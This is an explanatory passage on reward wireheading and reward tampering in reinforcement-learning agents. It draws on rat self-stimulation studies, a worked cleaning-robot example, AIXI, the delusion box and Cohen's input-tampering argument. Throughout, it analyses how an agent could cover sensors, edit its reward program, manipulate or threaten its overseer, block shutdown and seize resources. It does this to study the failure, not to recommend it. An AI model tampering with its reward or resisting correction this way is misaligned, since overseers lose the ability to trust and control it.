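# Reward wireheading in agents: why it arises and whether tamper-resistant logs of past experience could prevent it

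## What wireheading is

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces, carries or stores that reward, instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The word comes from science fiction, where a wirehead is a person with an electrode in the pleasure centre of the brain. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed it for programs and robots that learn from a numerical reward. For example, a robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt on the floor could wirehead by covering the camera instead of cleaning.

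Much of the research on wireheading tries to design agents that would have no reason to do it. Another approach is to protect part of the reward process with a tamper-resistant log, a record that accepts new entries but prevents the agent from changing old ones, or at least from changing them undetected. How far that could help depends on which part of the process the agent interferes with, and the literature does not distinguish those parts consistently.

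### Actions, observations and reward

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take. At each time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation oₜ (such as a camera picture) and a reward rₜ, a single number. The interaction history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, and some definitions also include the rewards. An agent rarely sees the whole state of the world, so the history is all the evidence it has. The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, takes the history as input and outputs the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

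A standard agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …, where the weights γ usually shrink so that distant rewards count for less. The numbers rₜ are the reward signal, and nothing else about the world enters the sum. The designers hope that this signal tracks the intended task, which is what they want done.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses notation that distinguishes the reward an agent receives from the reward the task intends. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The reward is written as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a setting that determines which reward function applies. Textbook theory uses one Θ, but the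 paper uses both Θₜ, the setting the machine is running at step t, and Θ*, the setting that matches the intended task. If something has altered Θₜ, the two settings give different rewards for the same arrangement of rocks and diamonds, and the agent receives the one from Θₜ.

Textbook theory also treats the agent as separate from its environment, connected to it by channels that the agent's actions cannot alter. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) call such agents dualistic in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. A robot in a house is instead an embedded agent, because its memory, its code and the computer that calculates its reward are physical parts of the world it acts on. It can in principle change anything it can reach with an arm or a network connection, which may well include the parts that determine its reward.

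### From a rat to a theory

The original wire was an electrode in a rat's brain. James Olds, a young psychologist, came to McGill University in 1953 and set out to stimulate a sleep-control area in the midbrain to learn whether animals would seek the current or avoid it. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account of what happened. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. The rat got a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back. By the next day, Olds could steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform, with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway along the right one. The rat ran to the halfway point, stopped there and never went on to the food. Nobody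 verified the electrode's exact location, but according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, x-ray images suggested it was in or near the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain.

Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student who had taught him how to implant electrodes, then let rats turn on the current themselves. They reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a neuroscience blog post from NeuWrite West, for three hours each press of a lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next half hour presses did nothing. For each electrode site, Olds and Milner compared the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once during the two periods. At some sites rats pressed much more when the lever worked, at others they avoided the lever, and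 at many the current made no difference. Olds and Milner described the control that septal stimulation had over the animals as "extreme".

A few years later, Olds (1958) reported higher rates in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Rats in a box with a pedal that delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered rewarding current, they stepped on it 200 or more times an hour, and 7,000 times an hour with electrodes in one part of the midbrain. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the current, and they tolerated far more pain to their feet than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate to eat.

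The early reports are milder and stranger than the popular version, in which the rats press until they starve. When the experimenter cut the current, the first rat in the lever box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with its electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24. Rats did forgo food to the point of starvation in other experiments, which offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day. It is also unclear whether the animals enjoyed the stimulation. Researchers first thought it produced pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward* describes a later view that it drives seeking. Stimulated animals run forward, sniff about and work harder for other rewards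 too.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven based a fictional addiction on these experiments. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and the books around it, a wirehead has an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centre, and usually dies of neglecting everything else. Theorists of artificial agents adopted the term. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the rat's action, which sent current down a wire to its reward centre, with an artificial agent's possible use of a delusion box, an imagined device that raises the reward the agent observes. Hibbard calls the analogy precise, but it seems looser in one respect. The experimenters ran the wire, and the rat only had to learn that a lever worked. An artificial agent might have to find or build the wire itself, so its abilities matter more than the rat's did. The analogy still holds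 in that an animal able to stimulate its own reward centre directly will often do so in preference to seeking the things that normally bring reward. The theory applies whether or not an agent feels pleasure, since it requires only a signal that the agent acts to increase.

### A cleaning robot and the places where it can cheat

Suppose a robot cleans a room. At every step its camera takes a picture, and a reward program gives the robot 1 if the floor looks clean in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The family and the dog keep bringing dirt in, so even a robot that cleans constantly receives only 0.6 per step on average. The robot can also cover its camera. This takes 3 steps, during which it receives no reward. After that, every picture passes as clean, and the robot receives 1 per step whatever is on the floor.

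Each evening the owner scores the robot's work on her phone, and the scores adjust the reward program, because she couldn't have written down in advance everything she means by "clean". A disk in the robot stores every picture, action and reward.

Covering the camera is input tampering, because the robot changes the information that reaches the reward function but not the function itself. The function still runs as written, but the image it receives no longer shows the floor.

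Reward-function tampering happens one stage later, when the robot changes whatever turns information about the world into reward. It might edit the program file so that every picture gets a reward of 1. The camera still works and the pictures still show the dirt, but the reward is 1 anyway. Everitt and colleagues also count tampering with the program's output as reward-function tampering, so the term covers a robot that writes a 1 directly into the memory cell where its learning algorithm reads the reward.

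The robot can use the evening scores to change the program without touching its code. It might log in to the owner's account and give itself top marks, or pester her until she gives in. The weak point may therefore be a person, who can't be secured the way a file can. Both methods are feedback tampering, which is a kind of reward-function tampering because the robot's actions leave it with the wrong reward function.

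In record tampering, the robot alters pictures already stored on its disk. For example, it replaces Tuesday's pictures of a floor with the dog's wet paw prints on it with pictures of a spotless floor. The edit gains the robot nothing if the reward program scores each new picture immediately and the old ones are never used again. But if the owner looks through the week's pictures before she scores, the program calculates a weekly bonus from them, or engineers retrain the robot on its stored experience, an edit to last Tuesday's pictures can raise the reward signal next Monday. Majha and colleagues describe a closely related case, in which a cleaning agent finds the memory address holding its reward and writes the highest possible value there.

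These possibilities depend on embeddedness to different degrees. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short post on an AI safety forum, says input tampering arises because a reward function has no direct access to the world. If two states of the world produce the same input, the function must assign them the same reward. This can happen even with an agent in a sealed simulation. An agent can tamper with the function or the signal only if they are somewhere its actions can reach.

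### Reward hacking that leaves everything intact

If the camera is on the wall, the robot can also do better than 0.6 in a quite different way, by cleaning the room once, then leaving and locking the door. No dirt comes in, so the floor stays clean and the reward is 1 per step. The camera records the floor accurately and the program is unchanged. The owner is still unhappy, because she wanted a clean room that she could sit in.

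The locked door is an example of reward hacking, the wider class of cases in which an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Wireheading also belongs to this class, but the locked door isn't wireheading, because the fault lies in the goal. The reward function rewarded cleanliness but left out usability, and the robot did what it was rewarded for. People call this specification gaming, or attribute it to a misspecified reward. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for an ever higher score, instead of finishing the course.

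*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the wider class. The proxy is the reward function that the agent optimises, and the true reward is the one that captures what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected true total. The clean-picture reward is hackable in two ways, through the cover and through the door. The definition doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't depend on why the proxy and the true reward diverge.

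Even the wider term, "reward hacking", is used loosely. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives one reading in which it means a relation between a trained model, the reward function that trained it and the true reward function. On that reading, nobody can diagnose reward hacking from behaviour alone. Some unintended solutions are also welcome. DeepMind (2020) put a robot that flipped over a Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by its Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. DeepMind admitted it had no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

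*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates wireheading from ordinary reward hacking because wireheading calls for a different architecture, whereas ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specified reward. Some people think the distinction is unnecessary because a reward that matches what people really want would cure both. The robot example supports the distinction, at least in the clear cases. A better reward function fixes the locked door, because its designer can deduct points when nobody can get in. But no function of the picture can fix the covered camera, because the function receives only the picture, and a good enough cover can imitate any picture that earns a reward.

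### The weather machine

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong tests the term on a harder series of cases, in which an AI controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite the counter that holds its reward, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It could seize all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or leave them unaltered but build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as clear wireheading. The AI could also raise the pressure everywhere by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This is certainly a failure to do what people wanted, but Armstrong doesn't consider it a central example of wireheading.

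He draws a definition from the cases. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards some goal. People meant the channel to measure that goal, but it stops doing so once the agent has interfered. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. A counter, a wire, a few officials and even all the barometers on Earth are tiny compared with the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide is on the same scale as the atmosphere, so it is not a narrow channel.

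The definition by stages, on which wireheading is interference with what produces, carries or stores the reward, sorts most of these cases in the same way. Rewriting the counter or the wire is tampering with the signal, making the threats is feedback tampering, and seizing the barometers is input tampering. The domes are harder to classify. Each barometer gives a true reading of the air around it, and an inspector who checked every instrument and every stored reading would find nothing wrong. The AI has broken only the connection between the air at the barometers and the air everywhere else. If that connection is part of the process that produces the reward, the domes are wireheading. It seems natural to say that it is, but then it's hard to say where the process ends and the rest of the world begins.

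Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by imagining that the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet. The AI has then raised the pressure of the air that everybody breathes, which is more or less what people asked for, yet there is no particular size at which it stopped cheating. A commenter on the post objected that this is not a true heap-of-sand puzzle, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. Simple goals would lead it to build either small domes or a single huge one. The commenter may be right about what AIs would build, but that doesn't make the term "wireheading" more precise, because a medium-sized dome would still need classifying if an AI built one.

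Sweeping dirt under the rug is the robot's equivalent of the medium-sized dome. The camera works correctly, and the floor in view really is clean. Someone who thinks the goal is a clean visible floor will call this a loophole, while someone who thinks the goal is a clean room will say the robot has manipulated the small part of it that the camera can see. Armstrong accepts that the answer depends on the observer in this way. If the designers cared only about the measurement, as they might in a contest for the highest score, taking over the measuring system would be the task. He also thinks the answer depends on how rich the setting is. The circling boat in CoastRunners probably isn't wireheading, he thinks, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. The same trick in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect the running of a whole city, would come much closer.

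### Competing maps of the territory

Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering, which they divide into reward-function tampering and RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). They note that a user expects a reward function to match the intended one, immediately or eventually, only under certain conditions, such as the agent not editing the code or corrupting the feedback. The user may never have stated these conditions. An agent tampers with the function when it influences the function by making one of them fail. This definition excludes gaming an intact function but includes stopping the user from correcting the function. Tampering can also become an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to obtain what the agent ultimately maximises. In their causal analysis, this requires that the agent can bring the tampering about and that the tampering increases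 the reward it observes.

Majha and colleagues diagram six things that an agent's actions might alter: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation signal, the function that produces observations, the agent's belief about the world, and the procedure that updates the belief. Which of these an agent has an incentive to alter depends on what its reward is based on. If reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains nothing from a false observation. In practice, reward has to depend on observations, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper with the observation signal or the function that produces it. If reward depends on beliefs instead, a robot gains nothing by closing its eyes, because doing so gives it no grounds for concluding that the dirt has gone. But its beliefs are stored in memory, where a sufficiently capable robot could edit them.

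Their formal definition compares two sets of policies. One belongs to the dualistic agent, whose actions affect only the state of the world, and the other to the partially embedded agent, whose actions can also affect at least one of the other places. An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets differ in every environment complex enough for the comparison to be meaningful, and strongly so if they have no policy in common. The definition doesn't mention the intended task, so, as Majha and colleagues admit, it may include desirable behavior. For example, a robot that wipes dust off its own lens counts as wireheading because it has acted on the function that produces its observations. Under Armstrong's definition the robot is not wireheading, because the camera measures the floor better once the lens is clean. Majha and colleagues also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming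 are the only two kinds of misalignment. The rug and the growing domes suggest that even if this is true, the line between the two is not sharp.

The same words also land in different places from one author to the next.

| Where the agent interferes | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Majha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward number, after the program has produced it | Reward-function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" | Wireheading | Wireheading, arrow 1 |
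| The reward program | Reward-function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" | Reward function tampering | Wireheading, arrow 2 |
| The feedback that adjusts the program | Reward-function tampering, "sometimes called feedback tampering" | No entry | No entry |
| The observations that reach the program | RF-input tampering | Reward function input tampering | Wireheading, arrows 3 and 4 |

So a claim that some design prevents wireheading is unclear unless the author specifies which rows it covers. The broad sense covers all four rows and also record tampering. Majha and colleagues' diagrams have no arrow for record tampering. Their reward and belief functions take the whole interaction history as input, on the implicit assumption that the stored record matches what happened.

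Abram Demski, who works on the theory of embedded agents, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one, according to how difficult it is to solve. In the easy problem, the designers have a box that computes the right reward, but they have connected it to the agent in the wrong way. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts the box's output and acts to make it large, so once it understands that it can open the box and change the contents, it will. The solution is to have the agent use the current box to evaluate each possible future, a design that Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation. If the robot considers a future in which it has rewritten its program and the floor is filthy, it gives that future the score that its current program gives a filthy floor. Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the difference between mentioning a word and using it,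 because the first maximises the output of "whatever the box contains", even if the contents change, while the second maximises the reward function that is in the box now.

The hard problem arises when the owner cannot specify what she means by a good job, so the robot has to learn it from her. A robot that works to satisfy her then has a reason to make her easier to satisfy. Demski knows of several partial approaches to this problem but no single one that removes it. When a reader asked him where the delusion box belonged, he divided that into an easy and a hard version too. An agent whose reward depends on its model of the world can handle the easy version, because the model includes the fact that the box produces illusions. The robot knows that there is a cover on the camera and gives itself no credit for the picture. The hard version arises because no agent's model of the world is perfect,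 so an agent can fall for an illusion that its model fails to represent as one.

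## Why a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward

Suppose the cleaning robot has n steps left and picks whatever earns the most total reward. If it cleans the whole time, it can expect 0.6n. If it covers the camera, it gets nothing for 3 steps and then 1 per step, for a total of n − 3. Covering the camera earns more when n − 3 is greater than 0.6n, which is true when n is above 7.5. With 7 steps left, cleaning earns slightly more (4.2 against 4). With 8 left, covering the camera earns slightly more, and with 20 left it earns 17 against 12.

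A robot with no fixed stopping time faces a similar choice. Suppose each step's reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, with γ below 1. Cleaning forever is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). The cover is worth γ³/(1 − γ), because its rewards start 3 steps late. The cover is worth more if γ³ is greater than 0.6, which means the robot must give later rewards enough weight that γ is above about 0.84.

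The robot may know that its owner wants a clean floor, but knowing this does not change its total reward, because the state of the floor affects the reward only through the picture.

### Four premises

For agents in general, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by the future reward it expects from them.
2. Its actions can reach the process that produces, carries or stores the reward.
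3. The agent can work this out.
4. Tampering brings more reward than the task does.

An agent that meets all four premises will tamper with its reward. That inference is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about the premises, each of which is false for some systems.

Critics of premise 1 point out that training with reward need not produce a system that aims at reward. As Hibbard proposed, designers could also build an agent that values states of the world, as represented in its model, rather than its inputs. Both points narrow the range of agents that the argument covers, but neither rebuts it for an agent that chooses by expected reward. People might still build such an agent because rewarding good work demands much less of the designer than specifying it. Anja Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that a designer who wants an agent to value patterns in the world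 has to describe those patterns in advance. A reward can instead come from someone who recognises good work when she sees it.

It can be hard to tell what an agent's actions can affect, and so whether premise 2 is true. The premise looks false for a chess program, whose only actions are legal moves. But some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent might use this bug to set its own score, even if it could do nothing except play the game. An agent might also influence its reward through people. Heinisch imagines an agent that receives reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The agent might threaten Bob, deceive him or get somebody else to replace him, and it could try at least the first two even if it could only send text. Engineers can put the reward program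 on a distant, locked machine, but information about the task still has to travel to that machine and the reward has to travel back.

Even if the cover is within reach, the robot might never discover what it does. A simple learner that repeats whatever has earned reward before would have to cover its camera by accident, taking three unrewarded steps before the reward arrived. This is a good reason to doubt premise 3 for simple learners. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions doesn't need to cover the camera by accident first. Everitt and colleagues argue that people can see how such exploits would raise the reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't. They leave open how much understanding this takes.

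Premise 4 must still hold after people respond to the tampering. Suppose that after each step with the cover on, there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner notices and switches the robot off for good. With 20 steps left, using the cover now earns about 8.3 on average instead of 17, so the robot does better to clean and collect 12. This is probably the most practical objection to the argument, and it applies well to clumsy tampering. But if the robot can first spend two steps blocking the door so that nobody can get in, it collects 15. Because that is more than 12, the owner's supervision has given the robot a reason to keep her out.

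### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues have a test of premise 2 that doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one node may influence the node it points to.

An instrumental goal must be something that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. Tampering with part of the reward process can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that part lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, from a decision to a reward. For the robot, one such path runs from its action to the camera lens, then to the picture, then to the reward. If the owner puts the camera in a ceiling housing that the robot cannot reach, she removes the arrow from the action to the lens. The robot then has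 no incentive to cover the lens, however capable it becomes.

A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another. If the reward program ignores the top strip of every picture, a sticker over that part of the lens doesn't change the reward. A robot with 5 steps left has an open path to the lens, but covering it would earn a reward of 2 and cleaning would earn 3. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. Anyone who finds a path still has to calculate whether tampering would earn more reward.

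They also give a rule for anything that affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent can have a reason to influence such a thing only to make it more informative. The rule covers the pictures on the robot's disk if only the robot reads them and it uses them to plan its next route. False pictures would just give it worse routes. If the owner also uses the pictures for her scores, they affect reward through those scores too, and the rule no longer applies.

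The test can give the wrong answer if the diagram is missing an arrow. Someone drawing a diagram of Super Mario, for example, would probably not have thought to include an arrow from the buttons to the memory that holds the score.

### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised to describe the best possible behaviour in an unknown world. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power, but it is useful here because its goal is unambiguous.

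AIXI starts from every computer program that could be generating its experience. Let h be its interaction history so far, including rewards. A program q is consistent with h if, when it receives AIXI's past actions as input, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards that AIXI received. AIXI gives each consistent program a weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of the programs consistent with h is ξ(h). After an action a, the probability of observing o and receiving reward r is the share of this weight that would survive:

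ξ(o, r | h, a) = ξ(haor) / ξ(h)

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a general value equation for agents of this kind. With reward as the thing to maximise, it becomes:

V(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × [r + max V(haor, a′)]

The sum is over every possible pair of observation and reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The value of an action is the average, over everything that might happen next, of the immediate reward plus the value of the best action that can follow. AIXI calculates this a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action with the highest value.

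The equation has no term for the floor, or for anything else the reward is supposed to measure. AIXI receives the number r as part of its input, and any sequence of actions that makes r large is as good as any other. Heinisch compares the reward to bars on a screen that AIXI acts to raise by any available means, without connecting them to any pattern in the world. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued earlier than Ring and Orseau did that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

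*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI as its model of a dualistic agent, which stands outside its world. AIXI considers only computable programs as models of the world, and no computable program can contain AIXI. It may therefore be bad at predicting what would happen if someone damaged the machine it ran on. But it can model cameras, wires and Bob like anything else outside itself, so it can have a reason to cover a camera even if it can't edit its own code.

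AIXI meets premise 1 by definition and comes close to meeting premise 3. It has unlimited power to draw conclusions from its history, but it doesn't always explore enough to learn the best behaviour, a flaw that Laurent Orseau identified in 2010. If it expects a test to lose too much reward, it may never find out what the cover would have done.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau ask whether agents other than reward maximisers would deceive themselves in the same way. They place a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before passing the result to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The robot's camera cover is a crude version that can show only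 one picture.

Ring and Orseau give four agents access to the box. All four plan in the same way as AIXI and differ only in what they maximise. Ring and Orseau's arguments about these agents are less rigorous than proofs, and rest on the assumption that each learning agent has already explored enough to think a box is likely to exist.

The reward maximiser sets the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For a robot that earns 0.6 per step without using the box, the threshold is about 0.71. This is an upper limit because the assumption of a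 perfect reward strongly favours not using the box, and a real agent might start using it at a much lower probability.

The goal-seeking agent receives a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the payoff. It uses the box whenever faking the observations is sufficiently quicker than reaching the goal. If faking takes two observations and reaching the goal takes ten actions, a 1 in 256 probability that the box exists is enough for the agent to try using it.

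The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for each observation it predicts correctly. The inner environment is complicated and will sometimes surprise the agent, so the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it has written itself, so it can't use them to rule out candidates that differ only in that world. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

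This last suggestion is hard to accept as engineering advice, since a knowledge-seeking robot would have no particular reason to clean the floor once it had learned how dirt behaves. The comparison still shows that agents can wirehead without a reward signal. The goal-seeker and the predictor have no such signal, yet both use the box because they can meet their objectives with inputs they write themselves.

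In this set-up, the environment cannot change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau next put the code inside the inner environment, which can then read and overwrite it. They work through a special case in which the code can only be the original reward maximiser or a simpleton, which takes the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original code is running, it sets the box to give a reward of 1. The agent therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it maximises reward by protecting its code. In this case, the optimal reward maximiser behaves just like what they call a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged.

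The reward maximiser can watch for threats while it tampers with its reward, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeker and the predictor generally have to replace their observations, which makes it harder for them to notice threats. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then falsify its observations. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since it can't choose informative actions without it, but survival alone doesn't satisfy its goal.

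### Does reward follow the task or the signal?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent comes to believe in the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to explain why a capable agent would start looking for a way to tamper with its reward when nobody has rewarded it for tampering.

Cohen's example removes the problem of specifying the task. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives this number as its reward. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. It could hypothesise that the reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number in the camera's picture. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's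 computer than the box is. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit all the past data equally well.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions under which this ambiguity would lead to catastrophe.

The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few runs of each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses. He thinks many economically valuable jobs also require an agent to learn what counts as success as it goes. A narrow task may not require this.

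Cohen then assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than its rival and only five rewards remain, a test is a waste of time. The agent should run the test if the hypotheses are comparably plausible, the future is long and a test sacrifices little. Cohen doesn't treat this assumption as trivial, because he has designed an agent that violates it.

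The third assumption is that the agent doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Cohen thinks a chess program would have this bias, because "winning earns reward" is a very simple hypothesis, whereas the rival hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it and a way of interfering with that computer. An agent that works in the wider world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

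The fourth is that an experiment sacrifices little reward compared with what the agent could gain from it. The cleaning robot shows how this interacts with the bias. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the hypothesis that reward depends on the picture and not the floor. It can test this by taking 3 steps to cover the lens and one more to see whether reward arrives, then returning immediately to cleaning if none does. With n steps left, the test is worth running when p is greater than 2.4/(0.4n − 0.6). This threshold is about a third when n is 20, but only 0.6 per cent when n is 1,000.

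If the robot instead weights hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does, the result depends on how much longer the picture hypothesis is than the floor hypothesis. If it needs 10 more bits, its odds are about 1 to 1,000, and the robot needs a little over 6,000 remaining steps to justify the test. If it needs 100 more bits, the robot needs more than 10³⁰ steps. So the third assumption seems to matter most, because a realistic number of steps can make up for a moderate bias against the picture hypothesis but not for a very large one.

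For the magic box, the experiment is to put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The agent gets the reward written on the paper, which disproves the distal model, and from then on it tries to maximise what the camera sees. No other result was possible, because the reward arrives through the camera whatever the designers meant to reward. No experiment can therefore disprove a model that describes the camera correctly. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

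One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This model is a little more complicated than the old one, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could add enough such complications that the agent would no longer consider it.

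The last two assumptions concern how bad the outcome could be. The fifth is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions has some way to gain the power it needs to secure its reward, up to taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents, including people, in any winnable contest. The robot could cover its camera even if both assumptions were false. They matter because Cohen expects people to shut down an agent if they notice it tampering, so an agent that couldn't stop them would gain little by tampering openly.

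He also doubts that other advanced agents would work as guards. If the guards are reward maximisers too, the first four assumptions apply to them, and the guarded agent could offer them permanent maximum reward in exchange for not interfering. This objection holds only if the guards are reward maximisers and have some reason to believe the offer.

### Idleness or defence

People disagree about what an agent would do after it had secured the highest possible reward. It would be a nuisance if it stopped working, like a robot that covers its camera and stands still, but much more dangerous if it went on to protect its reward supply.

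The rats are an obvious model for the idle agent, and a small computer experiment shows similar behaviour. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) runs simplified versions of AIXI in small grid worlds, where an agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward. One grid also has a tile that lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent searches normally until this tile is within the 6 steps it plans ahead, then heads straight for it. After that, every action earns the same reward, and the agent no longer does anything useful.

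Some agents would accept permanent idleness in exchange for maximal utility. In the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring, an agent can have maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action at every step. Heinisch works out which kinds of agent would agree. An agent that judges everything by the utility function it will hold at the end always accepts. An agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, measured by the function it holds at that step, accepts if the later gain outweighs any immediate loss.

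Neither example includes anything that could take the reward away. Nobody in Aslanides's grid can undo the modification, and the Gambit guarantees the reward. In an ordinary house, a robot that made itself a simpleton could not stop its owner from switching it off.

Cohen thinks this missing threat is decisive. During the interview, one of the hosts objected that an agent would find it easier to change a line of its own code than to take over the world, so it would change the code first and be content. Cohen answered that an agent which had set its reward to the maximum would still expect people to switch it off the next day. By the agent's own standard, editing the code is a poor plan unless it also prevents the shutdown. He added that if the agent could raise its probability of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do whatever that took, such as building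 a defence against comets. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which Cohen wrote with Hutter, argues that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera a little further.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a more general case for defence. If an agent treats its goal as settled, people who can revoke the goal or switch the agent off are a standing risk to it, whatever the goal is. The agent therefore has some reason to make them less likely to intervene. J. Dmitri Gallow has objected to such arguments that randomly chosen desires would produce only biases towards this behaviour, and that we should not give better than even odds to an agent promoting its own survival. Clark replies that a goal which needs the agent to keep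 running is less likely to succeed if someone stops the agent, and that this requires no assumption about random desires. The reply seems right for a reward maximiser, which collects reward only while it runs. But Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive and not its strength, so it doesn't predict what a particular agent will do.

Cohen accepts that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards shouldn't behave this way, because experiments and defences would use up too much of that time. An agent that looks further ahead may defend its reward first and then do nothing. The robot with 20 steps left could block the door, cover the camera and then stand still for the remaining 15. In a larger world, whether it ever stood still would depend on whether it could do more to lower the risk and whether it had any reason to avoid effort. People usually stop taking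 precautions when the trouble outweighs the benefit. A pure reward maximiser has no such stopping point unless its designers build one in, and Cohen said it was unclear how they would do that.

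## Whether trained AI systems tamper with their rewards

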